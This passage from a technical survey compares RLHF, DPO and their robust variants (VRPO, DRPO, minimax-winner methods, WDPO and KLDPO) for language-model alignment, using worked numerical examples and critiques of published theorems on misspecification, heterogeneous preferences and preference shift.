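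One example covers all four combinations. Two responses have reward 1, a third has reward 0, and the reference policy is uniform. In the restricted classes, the third response's features are the average of the other two responses' features. This gives the same one-parameter policy as before, with rewards of the form (c, −c, 0) up to a constant. The table shows the regularised objective at β = 0.1.

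| Reward class | Policy class | General result | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains r* | Contains π* | Equal | 0.959 | 0.959 |
| Contains r* | Restricted | RLHF at least as good | 0.890 | 0.667 |
| Restricted | Contains π* | DPO at least as good | 0.667 | 0.959 |
| Restricted | Restricted | Equal if the classes match | 0.667 | 0.667 |

In the second row, DPO cannot raise both good responses above the bad one. Its loss is symmetric in c and is minimised at c = 0, which gives the uniform policy. RLHF is given the true reward, so it can put nearly all the probability on one of the good responses. Correctly predicting the choice between the two good responses is useless here, but DPO's loss penalises errors in that prediction even when they would improve the policy.

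This example also shows where the local analysis fails. Since the two good responses have equal rewards, the local formula gives θ* = 0, and AuxDPO, like DPO, returns the uniform policy. That policy is optimal for β above 1/3. Below 1/3, moving far from the reference in either direction is better, which an approximation around the reference does not capture.

DPO's advantage in the third row arises in the same way. The restricted reward model fits a constant, so RLHF returns the reference policy. DPO fits no separate reward model and recovers π*. This case is realistic because developers often use a reward model much smaller than the policy. Shi and colleagues cite a reward model with 6 billion parameters and a policy with 175 billion. They also attribute DPO's win over reinforcement learning in one of the original DPO results to a relatively weak reward model.

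If the reward and policy classes are both too small and match exactly, RLHF and DPO fit the same reward and return the same policy. If one class contains the other, either method can do better, although some of the examples are contrived. In one example, the reward class contains a single wrong reward, which happens to break the tie between the good responses and raises RLHF to 0.729. In another, a larger reward class makes RLHF do worse than DPO, but only by about 0.000005.

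Online DPO, which gathers new comparisons from the current policy, does not reliably solve the problem. Shi and colleagues analyse a sampler designed to bring the online DPO loss closer to the regularised objective. With rewards of 12, 12 and 0, β = 1 and a limit on how far the policy can move, online DPO with this sampler still returns the uniform policy, with an objective of 8.0, while RLHF reaches 9.9. Ordinary online sampling does help with rewards of 24, 12 and 0 and matching restricted classes. Online DPO then reaches 20.3, while RLHF and offline DPO both reach 15.6.

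To test the predictions, Shi and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, with another model supplying the true rewards. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. RLHF did better than online DPO with the perfect reward and the weak policy, but worse with the weak reward and the full policy. RLHF also did worse when both were weak, which they attribute to the very weak reward model. The experiments used one small model and three random seeds.

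### Bounding the loss from misspecification

Shi and colleagues also bound the loss by the largest error in any reward difference. For DPO,

$$J_\beta(\pi^\star)-J_\beta(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}})\le\max_{y,y'}\Big|\big(r^\star(y)-r^\star(y')\big)-\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\Big|.$$

In the proof, the gap equals the average error in reward differences between responses from π* and responses from the learned policy, minus a KL term. Dropping the KL term and replacing the average with the maximum gives the bound.

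For RLHF, the bound adds two terms. One is the largest error of the reward model, and the other is the largest difference between the fitted reward and the implicit reward of the policy that RLHF returns. The second term is zero if the policy class can express every reward in the reward class.

These bounds hold for any class and any β, but they can be very loose. In the three-response example with only pair 1–3, the largest error is 3, which exceeds the range of rewards, while the actual gap at β = 10 is 0.098. The bounds do not account for how a large β keeps the two policies close together, so that most of the error cancels in the average. They also compare each method with the best unrestricted policy, so a small bound requires a small error on every pair of responses, including those that neither policy would produce.

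### Sparse rewards and sample size

A large policy class avoids misspecification, but it may need more data. Shi and colleagues argue that a policy has to learn something more complicated than the reward. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy chooses one token at a time, so the probability of each token has to reflect the rewards of everything that could follow it:

$$q^\star(\text{token})=\beta\log\mathbb E_{\text{next}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\exp\left(\frac{q^\star(\text{next})}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

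At the last token, q* equals the reward. Suppose that after a certain first token, the reference policy produces a response with reward 1 half the time and reward 0 otherwise. The first token's value q* is then 0.93 at temperature β = 0.1 and 0.51 at β = 10. The policy must therefore encode the reference model and the temperature as well as the reward, and a simple reward can produce complicated values.

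To prove that this can cost data, Shi and colleagues construct a task with responses of two tokens. The reward depends on only k of the d features of the first token, plus a known term for the second. A reward model can exploit this sparsity. The policy's first-token coefficients also include the value of the second token, which depends on all d features, so they are not sparse. With n comparisons, the mean squared errors in the reward differences have these rates, up to logarithms of the confidence level:

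| Method | Error | With d = 1,000, k = 50, n = 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, at most k non-zero coefficients | k log d / n | 0.000035 |
| Reward model, ℓ₁ penalty | √(k log d / n) | 0.0059 |
| DPO | d / n | 0.0001 |

Here k is 5% of d, within the 4.2% to 7.5% range that Shi and colleagues cite for a reward model with frozen features. Ignoring constants, the sparse reward model is about three times as accurate as DPO. However, finding the best k coefficients generally requires searching a huge number of subsets. The ℓ₁ penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the coefficients, is practical to compute, but its guarantee is weaker than DPO's in this case.

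The lower bound for DPO applies only when n is at least of order d² log d, about 7 million in the example. The ℓ₁ guarantee improves on d/n only when n is below d²/(k log d), about 2,900. Ignoring constants, these ranges do not overlap for any d and k, so the theorem establishes an advantage only for the method that is hard to compute. At the example's values of d and k, the corresponding bounds on the regularised gap do not separate RLHF from DPO either.

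The construction also favours RLHF. Every response repeats its first token, and both methods are given the correct coefficients for the second. The lower bound for DPO treats the first-token coefficients as an unknown vector with no structure. A learner could work out the non-sparse part from the known features and reference policy, then fit only the sparse reward, which is effectively what RLHF does. Shi and colleagues agree that the two methods need the same amount of data in the standard log-linear setting.

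Their language-model experiment supports the broader argument without relying on this construction. They trained the same GPT-2 model either as a reward model or with DPO, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which response was better or safer. For both judgements, the explicit reward model outperformed DPO's implicit reward as the number of comparisons fell.

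## When preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model is wrong if a function other than the logistic links rewards to choice probabilities, if preferences are circular, or if the dataset pools people with different rewards. A larger policy class does not help, because the error is in the assumption about how the labels arise.

The least harmful departure from the Bradley–Terry model is a different curve relating reward differences to choice probabilities. Suppose annotators prefer one response to another with probability σ(Δ/2) instead of σ(Δ), where Δ is the first response's reward minus the second's. DPO then estimates half of each difference, so it returns the policy that the correct rewards would give at twice the temperature. With unlimited data and an unrestricted policy class, DPO still ranks the responses correctly for any strictly increasing curve, provided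 all annotators share the same reward.

### Pooling people who want different things

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide annotators into types. Each type has its own reward and follows the Bradley–Terry model, and the goal is a single policy that maximises the average reward over types. They acknowledge that weighting everyone equally is a social rather than technical choice. In one of their examples, two types are equally common. Type A gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and type B gives them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so response 2 is best.

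| Comparison | Type A | Type B | Pooled probability | Probability implied by average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.993 | 0.002 | 0.498 | 0.378 |
| 1 over 3 | 0.881 | 0.269 | 0.575 | 0.622 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.047 | 0.993 | 0.520 | 0.731 |

In the first row, the pooled probability corresponds to a reward difference of −0.008, while the true average difference is −0.5. The logistic curve is nearly flat at these values, so type B's preference of 6 affects the pooled probability hardly more than type A's preference of 5.

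When two equally sized groups compare a single pair of responses, pooling their preferences distorts the size of the average reward difference but never its sign. With three responses, pooling can also change their order. In one example, the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, the reference policy is uniform and β = 0.1. DPO then chooses response 1 about 62% of the time and response 2 about 32%, while the policy that is optimal for the average reward chooses response 2 more than 99% of the time.

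DPO in fact ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative from the dataset. This follows from setting the derivative of the loss to zero. If 𝒟 is the distribution from which the dataset draws its responses, the implicit reward r̂ of an unrestricted policy satisfies

$$\sum_{y'}\mathcal D(y')\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)=\sum_{y'}\mathcal D(y')\,P(y\succ y').$$

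The right-hand side is the Borda count of y, and the left-hand side increases with r̂(y), so both give the same ranking.

The Borda count depends on 𝒟, but the average reward does not. If responses 1 and 2 are equally common in the example, DPO ranks response 2 first when response 3 makes up less than about 3.7% of the data, and response 1 first when it makes up more. The ranking now also depends on the shape of the curve. With uniform sampling, replacing σ(Δ) with σ(Δ/2) puts response 2 back in first place.

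To see how often this might happen with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 of the questions (20%), changing the sampling distribution could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top answer. The problem is therefore plausible, but these figures come from survey answers and a fitted choice model, so they don't measure how often it occurs in language-model data.

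### What anonymous comparisons cannot reveal

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking of responses by average reward from preference data that lacks information about the annotators, if there are at least two responses, at least two types of annotator and a continuous preference model.

For example, the earlier 60% majority for A over B could come from a reward difference of 0.41 shared by everyone, or from a population in which two thirds favour A by 2.18 and the rest favour B by 6. In the second case, the average reward is higher for B by 0.54. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) raises the further possibility that some annotators have no preference and choose only because the form requires an answer.

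Learning the average reward becomes possible if every type labels every pair. Suppose that there are m equally common types, and Δ_u is type u's reward difference between the two responses. The probability that all of them choose the first response, divided by the probability that all choose the second, is

$$\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big).$$

The exponent is m times the average difference, so running DPO on only the unanimous pairs, with β multiplied by m in the loss, recovers the optimal policy for the average reward. This discards a lot of data. In the example, the two types agree about responses 1 and 2 only 0.9% of the time, so 100,000 doubly labelled comparisons of that pair would leave about 900.

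Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any loss that recovers the optimal policy must discard every pair on which the types disagree. The result assumes that each type's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the loss depends on the prompt and responses only through π and π_ref. Methods that fit a separate reward model for each type and average them can use all the data, but they need more training and storage.

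A cheaper correction needs only pairs of choices by the same person. These allow the developer to estimate how much reward differences vary between people, and to add a variance term to DPO's predicted probability:

$$\mathbb E_u[\sigma(\Delta_u)]\approx\sigma(\bar\Delta)+\tfrac12\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

This approximation works when people differ only slightly, but for responses 1 and 2 above it gives a probability of 1.25, which is impossible. Response times are another possible source of information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) derives an unbiased estimate of the average reward from a weighted average of how long annotators take to choose.

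Using the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. Training DPO on unanimous labels raised its agreement with the average reward from 67.4% to 71.7%. They generated labels for each pair until all three types agreed, which is impossible with real annotators, so the experiment does not account for the effect of discarding data.

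### VRPO: using the reference policy to reduce variance

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO) for cases where the main model may be wrong, either because preferences do not follow Bradley–Terry or because the reward class is too small. VRPO is designed to estimate the best parameters of that wrong model more precisely.

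The extra information comes from the reference policy. Developers who know the policy that generated the responses can sample as many new pairs from it as they like. These pairs have no human labels, so VRPO first trains an auxiliary preference model, p_η, to predict the missing labels. The auxiliary model can be larger than the main model, or a more general kind that allows circular preferences.

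Write ℓ_θ(a, b, z) for the usual loss on a pair with label z, and ℓ̄_θ(a, b) for its average over the labels that the auxiliary model predicts. Omitting prompts, VRPO minimises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\ell_\theta(a_i,b_i,z_i)-\bar\ell_\theta(a_i,b_i)\Big]+\mathbb E_{a,b\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\bar\ell_\theta(a,b)\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The other two cancel on average if the reference policy is correct, whatever the auxiliary model predicts. In a particular dataset, some pairs will by chance appear more often than expected. The second term removes the predictable effect of those pairs on the loss, and the third replaces it with its true average.

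Let θ̄ be the parameters that minimise the expected loss, θ̂ the ordinary estimate and θ̃ the VRPO estimate. With a known reference policy, the main theorem states that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta)-\mathrm{Var}(\tilde\theta)=\frac{A^{-1}HA^{-1}}{n}+R_1+R_2.$$

Here A is the curvature of the expected loss, λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of A, and d is the number of parameters. The remainder R₁ arises because the loss is nonlinear and is of order (d/n)^(3/2)/λ_min². R₂ is of order e²/(nλ_min²), where e is the auxiliary model's largest error in any preference probability. H measures how much the expected gradient at θ̄ varies between response pairs for the same prompt. If the model is correctly specified, the expected gradient is zero on every pair, so H is zero and VRPO gives no first-order improvement. If the model is misspecified, its errors have different directions on different pairs,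 so H is positive.

The mean squared error around θ̄ also falls, because both estimates have a bias of order d/(nλ_min), which is small compared with their standard deviations. The last term in the formula is of order 1/n, like the gain itself, so the gain is certain only if the auxiliary model becomes accurate. The proof also treats that model as fixed, although in the experiments it is trained on the same comparisons.

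In the three-response example from the previous section, the class can express only rewards of the form (c, −c, 0). When all three pairs are equally common, DPO converges to c = −0.43. In large samples, VRPO with a perfect auxiliary model reduces the variance of c by 15%, the same reduction as using about 18% more data. An auxiliary model that predicts 50% for every pair would increase the variance by 7%.

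With 6,000 comparisons, VRPO reduces the standard error from 0.019 to 0.018. But the estimate still converges to −0.43, whereas exact RLHF at β = 1 gives −1.00. VRPO therefore leaves the error from misspecification unchanged, and in this example that error is about 30 times the standard error.

Ye and colleagues also claim a smaller suboptimality gap. In their theorem, the expected gap equals the gap at θ̄, plus a term proportional to the variance, plus a remainder of order n^(−3/2), so reducing the variance reduces the gap. This result requires that θ̄, which best fits the choices, also maximises the true reward within the class. They call the assumption restrictive, and it fails in the three-response example, where lowering c below −0.43 would increase the reward. At β = 1, the expected reward curves upwards at the DPO solution, so the variance term has the opposite sign. They give a second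 bound without the assumption, but a lower upper bound does not guarantee a better policy.

VRPO's double robustness guarantee applies only when the main model is correct. Its estimate is then consistent if either the reference policy or the auxiliary model is also correct. If the auxiliary model is correct, the first two terms of the loss cancel on average, and the third has the correct minimum for pairs from any policy that varies its responses.

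In the main language-model experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue dataset. GPT-4o-mini judged its responses at five sampling temperatures.

| VRPO against | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| DPO | 78–81 |
| DPO with a hinge loss | 81–84 |
| rDPO, which corrects for flipped labels | 59–72 |
| Dr. DPO, a distributionally robust variant | 53–64 |

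On the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, VRPO's length-controlled win rate against the supervised model was 93.0%, compared with 92.2% for Dr. DPO and 83.9% for DPO. VRPO's advantage over DPO was smaller on Reddit summaries, where the reference policy did not match the source of the responses.

These gains are larger than the theory suggests, and variance reduction may not fully explain them. The HH responses came from other models, and Ye and colleagues trained their reference policy to imitate those responses. If the imitation is imperfect, the extra terms no longer cancel, and VRPO partly learns the auxiliary model's preferences on new responses. The experiment also used a hinge loss, which has a kink and so does not meet the theorem's smoothness condition.

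### DRPO: when one of two models is right

Doubly robust preference optimisation (DRPO), the method in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, changes the objective as well as the estimator. It maximises the probability that the policy's responses are preferred to the reference policy's, which can be defined without a reward function.

DRPO estimates this win rate for a policy π using an estimated reference policy π̂_ref and a preference model ĝ. It starts with the win rate that ĝ predicts, then adds a correction based on the errors of ĝ on the labelled pairs, weighted by π/π̂_ref to represent responses from π.

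Suppose that π always gives response A, the reference policy gives A and B half the time each, and people prefer A to B 80% of the time. The true win rate is 65%, counting identical responses as ties. If the preference model ĝ puts A's chance of beating B at only 60%, the predicted win rate is 55%. With the correct reference policy, the correction adds the missing 10 points. With the correct preference model, the prediction errors average zero, so the correction also averages zero even if the reference policy is wrong. If ĝ is 60% and π̂_ref gives A a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the weights are 25% too large, so the correction adds 12.5 points and the estimate is 67.5%. The remaining error of 2.5 points is the product of the two errors, 10 points and 25%.

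The bound for the trained policy has the same product. Its shortfall in win rate, compared with the best policy in the class, is at most of order

$$\beta+\sqrt{\frac vn}+\frac vn+\left\lVert\frac{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\right\rVert\,\lVert\hat g-g^\star\rVert,$$

where v measures the complexity of the policy class and g* is the true preference function. The conclusions depend on which models are right:

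| Correct model | What DRPO guarantees |
|---|---|
| Reference policy only | The best win rate in the class, as n grows and β goes to 0 |
| Preference model only | The same |
| Neither | An error at most proportional to the product of the two models' errors |
| Bradley–Terry, with π* in the class | A bound on expected reward, with the reward model's error in place of that of ĝ |

In the last case, the corresponding bounds for RLHF and DPO are more sensitive to errors, because RLHF's bound contains the full error of the reward model and DPO's contains the full error of the reference policy.

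The theorem assumes that a constant bounds π/π_ref and π/π̂_ref for every policy in the class. This is the global coverage condition again, so DRPO's protection against misspecified models does not extend to missing data. In practice, DRPO also clips large weights, which reintroduces some bias.

On Reddit summaries, where the reference policy was wrong, DRPO beat three noise-robust variants of DPO in 63.5% to 72.5% of comparisons. On HH dialogues, DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat RLHF 57% of the time and performed about as well as DPO. DRPO with a more general preference model did best.

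### The minimax winner

A high win rate against the reference policy is not always a good target. Suppose that people prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 60%. Against a uniform reference policy, A wins 60% of the time, C 50% and B 40%, again counting identical responses as ties. DRPO with a small β would therefore always give A, even though most people prefer C to A. DPO would give A 98% of the time at β = 0.1.

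An alternative is to look for a policy that no rival can beat. Let P(a ≻ b) be the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b, assuming only that P(a ≻ b) + P(b ≻ a) = 1. The win rate of policy π against π′, written P(π ≻ π′), is the average of this probability over responses drawn from the two policies. The minimax winner is the policy with the highest worst-case win rate. It is an equilibrium strategy in a game where two players each choose a policy to maximise their win rate against the other. Because the game is symmetric, the minimax winner wins at least half the time against every rival.

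The duality gap measures how far a policy falls short of this:

$$\mathrm{DG}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}P(\pi'\succ\pi)-\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi')=2\max_{\pi'}P(\pi'\succ\pi)-1.$$

A policy that always gives A has a gap of 0.2, because C beats A 60% of the time. The minimax winner gives A and B with probability one sixth each and C with probability two thirds. Every response beats this mixture exactly half the time, so the mixture's gap is zero.

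Anonymous comparisons are enough to determine win rates, even when annotators differ, but win rates do not reflect how strongly people feel. In the earlier example with a 60% majority, A is the minimax winner in both populations, even though B has the higher average reward in one of them.

### Why covering one good policy is no longer enough

χPO's guarantee for rewards compares the learned policy with one well-covered policy. The duality gap compares it with the strongest rival, which may give responses that the data hardly cover. Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage is therefore insufficient for general preferences, whatever the algorithm.

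A small example, different from theirs, shows the difficulty. The reference policy gives responses A and B almost half the time each, and people are evenly split between them. Responses C and D are so rare that the dataset contains neither. C loses to every other response, while D always beats A and ties with B. Always giving B is a minimax winner, and its coverage coefficient is about 2.

The learner cannot tell from the data which common response is safe or which rare response is strong, so four cases are equally plausible. If the learner gives a common response, the strong rare response beats the safe one half the time and the other one always, an average of 75%. If the learner gives a rare response, the strong one ties with itself and always beats the worthless one, so its win rate again averages 75%. Every policy therefore has a duality gap of at least 0.5 in one of the four cases, even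 though the data cover a minimax winner well in all of them.

Huang and colleagues extend χPO to this setting with self-play, in which the policy improves over several rounds by competing against its current version. The resulting algorithm, Iterative χPO, needs a local coverage condition, which is stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than global coverage. This condition is also weaker than unilateral concentrability, an earlier condition that requires the data to cover the minimax winner paired with every possible rival.

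The guarantee depends on a coverage radius C. Competing policies whose coverage coefficient is at most C are close enough to the data for the learner to estimate their performance. Policies with a larger coefficient may perform better than these, and the bound has to include that possible extra advantage. Increasing C reduces the extra advantage but makes the estimates less reliable.

The change-of-measure argument for χPO indicates how fast the estimates deteriorate. The learner now needs the error on pairs with one response from the rival π′ and one from its own policy π̂. If err is the root-mean-square error of the estimated preference function on pairs from π_ref, then

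$$\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi',\,b\sim\hat\pi}\big|\hat P(a\succ b)-P(a\succ b)\big|\le\sqrt{C^{\pi'}C^{\hat\pi}}\;\mathrm{err}.$$

When both coefficients are at most C, the error is at most C·err, whereas the bound for a single policy has √C in place of C. Suppose err is 0.01, and rivals outside the radius add 0.10 to the bound at C = 4 and 0.01 at C = 25. The totals are then 0.14 and 0.26, so the smaller radius gives the better bound. With a hundred times as much data, err is about 0.001 and the totals are 0.104 and 0.035, so the larger radius is better. More data extends the guarantee to more distant rivals, but not to rivals that give responses absent from the data. Zhou and colleagues later adapted this approach to labels that are private and corrupted.

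## Distributionally robust DPO: guarantees when preferences shift

The guarantees so far cover a policy's performance on the same prompts and the same people's preferences as in the training data. Users in another country or a few years later may ask different questions and prefer different answers, a change researchers call preference shift.

Distributionally robust optimisation deals with such shifts by minimising the worst average loss over every distribution within a stated distance of the data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, apply it to DPO. Let z be one example (a prompt, two responses and a label), P° the distribution behind the training data and ℓ(z; θ) the DPO loss. The objective is

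$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\;\mathbb E_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The radius ρ sets how large a shift the policy must withstand. The method is called Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) when D is the Wasserstein distance and KLDPO when D is the KL divergence. If the users' distribution lies inside the set, their average loss cannot exceed the maximum over the set, even though training uses no data from them.

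### Which shifts each set contains

A KL set contains only reweightings of the training distribution, because any example that P° never produces would make the divergence infinite. Suppose two groups ask about different subjects and supply 90% and 10% of the training data. A deployment in which they are equally common has a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51. A deployment that includes a group whose questions never occur in training is outside the set at any radius. In practice, the n recorded comparisons replace P°, so the KL set can only change their weights and cannot add a prompt or reverse a recorded label.

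The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$W_p(P,P^\circ)=\min_\gamma\Big(\mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim\gamma}\big[d(z,z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

where γ ranges over the joint distributions with marginals P and P°, and d is a distance between examples. A Wasserstein set can therefore contain examples that never occurred in training. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023) notes this advantage, and adds that two distributions can have the same KL divergence from the training data although one is a much larger shift.

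The choice of d determines which shifts the set covers. If reversing a label counts as a distance of 1 and p = 1, a set of radius 0.1 includes every way of reversing up to a tenth of the labels, even the most damaging one. Random flips at a known rate are a milder problem. If d assigns a very large distance to reversing a label, the set protects mainly against changes in wording.

Other methods restrict the set to one kind of shift. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) considers shifts in prompts, measured by total variation distance, and proves that its optimiser converges. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that only the labels need protection, because developers control how they collect prompts and responses.

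*TPO* (2026) derives the loss for label shifts under a Wasserstein constraint. Let m be the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Reversing the label raises the loss by m, so allowing a fraction ρ of reversals adds ρ·max(m, 0). With ρ = 0.1, the loss for a single recorded choice is smallest at m = ln 9 ≈ 2.2, whereas the ordinary DPO loss keeps falling as m grows.

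### The sample-size theorems

Xu and colleagues use the log-linear policies described earlier, with coefficient vectors of length at most B. They also assume that the data cover every feature direction:

$$\mathbb E_P\big[\bar\psi\,\bar\psi^\top\big]\succeq\lambda I\quad\text{for every }P\text{ in the set},$$

where ψ̄ is the difference between the two responses' features. The smallest eigenvalue must be at least λ under every shifted distribution as well as the training one. Enlarging the set can only lower λ. A large enough Wasserstein set contains a distribution in which both responses are always identical, and the assumption then fails.

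Let θ^W minimise the WDPO loss with unlimited data, and θ_n^W with n comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ, the theorem states that

$$\lVert\theta_n^W-\theta^W\rVert^2\le\frac{K}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8\log(2/\delta)}{n}},\qquad K=\log\big(1+e^{4\beta B}\big),\quad \gamma=\frac{\beta^2e^{4\beta B}}{(1+e^{4\beta B})^2}.$$

K is an upper bound on the loss for any example, and γ bounds its curvature from below. For KLDPO, the factor t_max·exp(L/(2t_min)) replaces K. Here L bounds the loss, and t_min and t_max bound the multiplier on the KL constraint. (Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses, gives exp(L/t_min) instead.)

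The squared error is of order n^(−1/2) for both methods, so the error is of order n^(−1/4). The same paper proves an error of order n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound therefore takes 16 times as much data for the robust methods and four times as much for ordinary DPO. The table applies the published bounds to ten features, with β = 0.1, B = 1, δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.4, the largest λ possible for that many features.

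| Squared error guaranteed | Comparisons, DPO | Comparisons, WDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 million | 27 million |
| 0.1 | 9 million | 2.7 billion |
| 0.01 | 90 million | 270 billion |

The squared distance between any two coefficient vectors in this class is at most 4, so the WDPO bound is uninformative below about 1.7 million comparisons.

The proof starts from a duality result that rewrites the maximum over distributions as an average over the training distribution:

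$$\max_{P:\,W_p(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell]=\min_{\eta\ge0}\Big\{\eta\rho^p+\mathbb E_{z\sim P^\circ}\Big[\max_{z'}\big(\ell(z';\theta)-\eta\,d(z,z')^p\big)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The inner maximum lies between 0 and K, so Hoeffding's inequality bounds the difference between its sample average and its mean. The robust loss of θ_n^W therefore exceeds the minimum by at most K√(2 log(2/δ)/n). The average loss has curvature of at least γλ under every distribution in the set, and taking the maximum preserves this. The squared distance from θ_n^W to θ^W is then at most 2/(γλ) times the excess loss, which gives the theorem.

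Sahu and Wells (2025), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, point out a gap in this argument. The inequality holds for a policy fixed in advance, but the proof applies it to θ_n^W, which depends on the data. Their fix makes the inequality hold for all policies at once, replacing log(2/δ) with a term of order d log n, where d is the number of features. The rate in n stays the same up to a logarithmic factor.

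The excess-loss bound is more useful than the parameter bound. For any deployment distribution Q in the set,

$$\mathbb E_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta_n^W)\big]\le\min_\theta\max_{P}\mathbb E_P[\ell(z;\theta)]+K\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

With the values above and n = 100,000, the last term is 0.008, or about 0.04 after the repair, ignoring constants. The reference policy has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so this error is small. However, the inequality concerns how well the implicit reward predicts the new users' choices, and doesn't bound the expected reward they receive. The earlier three-response example shows that a policy can be bad even when its implicit reward predicts choices well.

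### Where the slower rate comes from

Xu and colleagues attribute the n^(−1/4) rate to the difficulty of differentiating a maximum over distributions, and leave a better rate as an open question. Their proof is certainly loose when the radius ρ is very small. As ρ approaches 0, WDPO becomes DPO, whose error is of order n^(−1/2), but the theorem still gives n^(−1/4). The rate is slower because the proof first bounds the excess loss at order n^(−1/2) and then converts that bound into one on the squared distance.

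For KLDPO, the duality formula suggests that the slow rate is an artifact of the proof at larger radii too. The worst-case loss equals

$$\min_{t>0,\;c}\Big\{\mathbb E_{z\sim P^\circ}\Big[t\,e^{(\ell(z;\theta)-c)/t-1}\Big]+t\rho+c\Big\}.$$

Training therefore chooses θ and two extra numbers to minimise an ordinary average. Standard large-sample theory gives an error of order n^(−1/2) for such an estimate, provided the minimum is inside the allowed range and the average curves upwards in every direction there. This argument gives no explicit bound for a particular n.

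Sahu and Wells prove a finite-sample bound of order d/n on the squared error, but for a different loss. Their method builds on REBEL, which samples responses from the current policy and fits the policy's log-probability changes to reward differences by least squares. The theorem covers Wasserstein and KL sets, under extra regularity conditions. Sahu and Wells list the same rate for WDPO and KLDPO among their contributions, but in their discussion and conclusion they only conjecture it for DPO losses. The faster finite-sample rate for robust DPO is therefore plausible, but neither paper establishes it.

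### A gradient penalty and a reweighting

A developer cannot search over every distribution in the set, so Xu and colleagues approximate the maximum. For WDPO with p = 2, suppose that each example moves a small distance s_i in the direction that raises its loss fastest. Its loss rises by about s_i times the length of its gradient. If the root mean square of the distances is at most ρ, the largest average increase is the penalty in

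$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(z_i;\theta)+\rho\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert\nabla_z\ell(z_i;\theta)\rVert^2}.$$

In the supporting theorem, ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is about 0.003 at n = 100,000. A change in the user population does not shrink as the developer collects more training data, so the theorem better supports using the penalty to guard against sampling error than against a fixed preference shift.

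The implementation departs further from the theory. Tokens are discrete, so it differentiates with respect to their embeddings, the vectors that represent them inside the network. The labels stay fixed when it takes this gradient, so the penalty protects against small changes in the text but not against people disagreeing with the recorded choice. The implementation also drops the square root to reduce noise in small batches.

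KLDPO changes the weight of each example instead:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{\ell(z_i;\theta)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\ell(z_j;\theta)/\tau}}.$$

The worst case in a KL set has exactly this form, but the developer chooses τ directly instead of calculating it from ρ. If three examples have losses of 0.2, 0.7 and 2.0, the model assigns the recorded choices probabilities of 82%, 50% and 14%.

| τ | Weight, loss 0.2 | Weight, loss 0.7 | Weight, loss 2.0 | Weighted loss | KL from equal weights |
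|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (DPO) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.967 | 0.000 |
| 5 | 0.283 | 0.312 | 0.405 | 1.085 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.190 | 0.695 | 1.547 | 0.282 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.067 | 0.908 | 1.868 | 0.737 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 | 1.099 |

At τ = 1, the third example gets 70% of the weight, so KLDPO has more than doubled its influence. This is the intended effect if the example records a minority's real preference, but it amplifies a mistake if the annotator clicked the wrong button, and we cannot tell which from the loss alone.

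### Experiments

Xu and colleagues ran the most controlled test, using GPT-2 and a classifier that scores text for emotions. They combined the anger and fear scores into one reward, with a weight of 0.1 on anger, and used the Bradley–Terry model to generate training labels from it. They then evaluated the policies on rewards that gave more weight to anger and less to fear. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the weights moved away from it, while WDPO and KLDPO were more stable. Sahu and Wells ran the same kind of test and described the improvement over DPO as modest.

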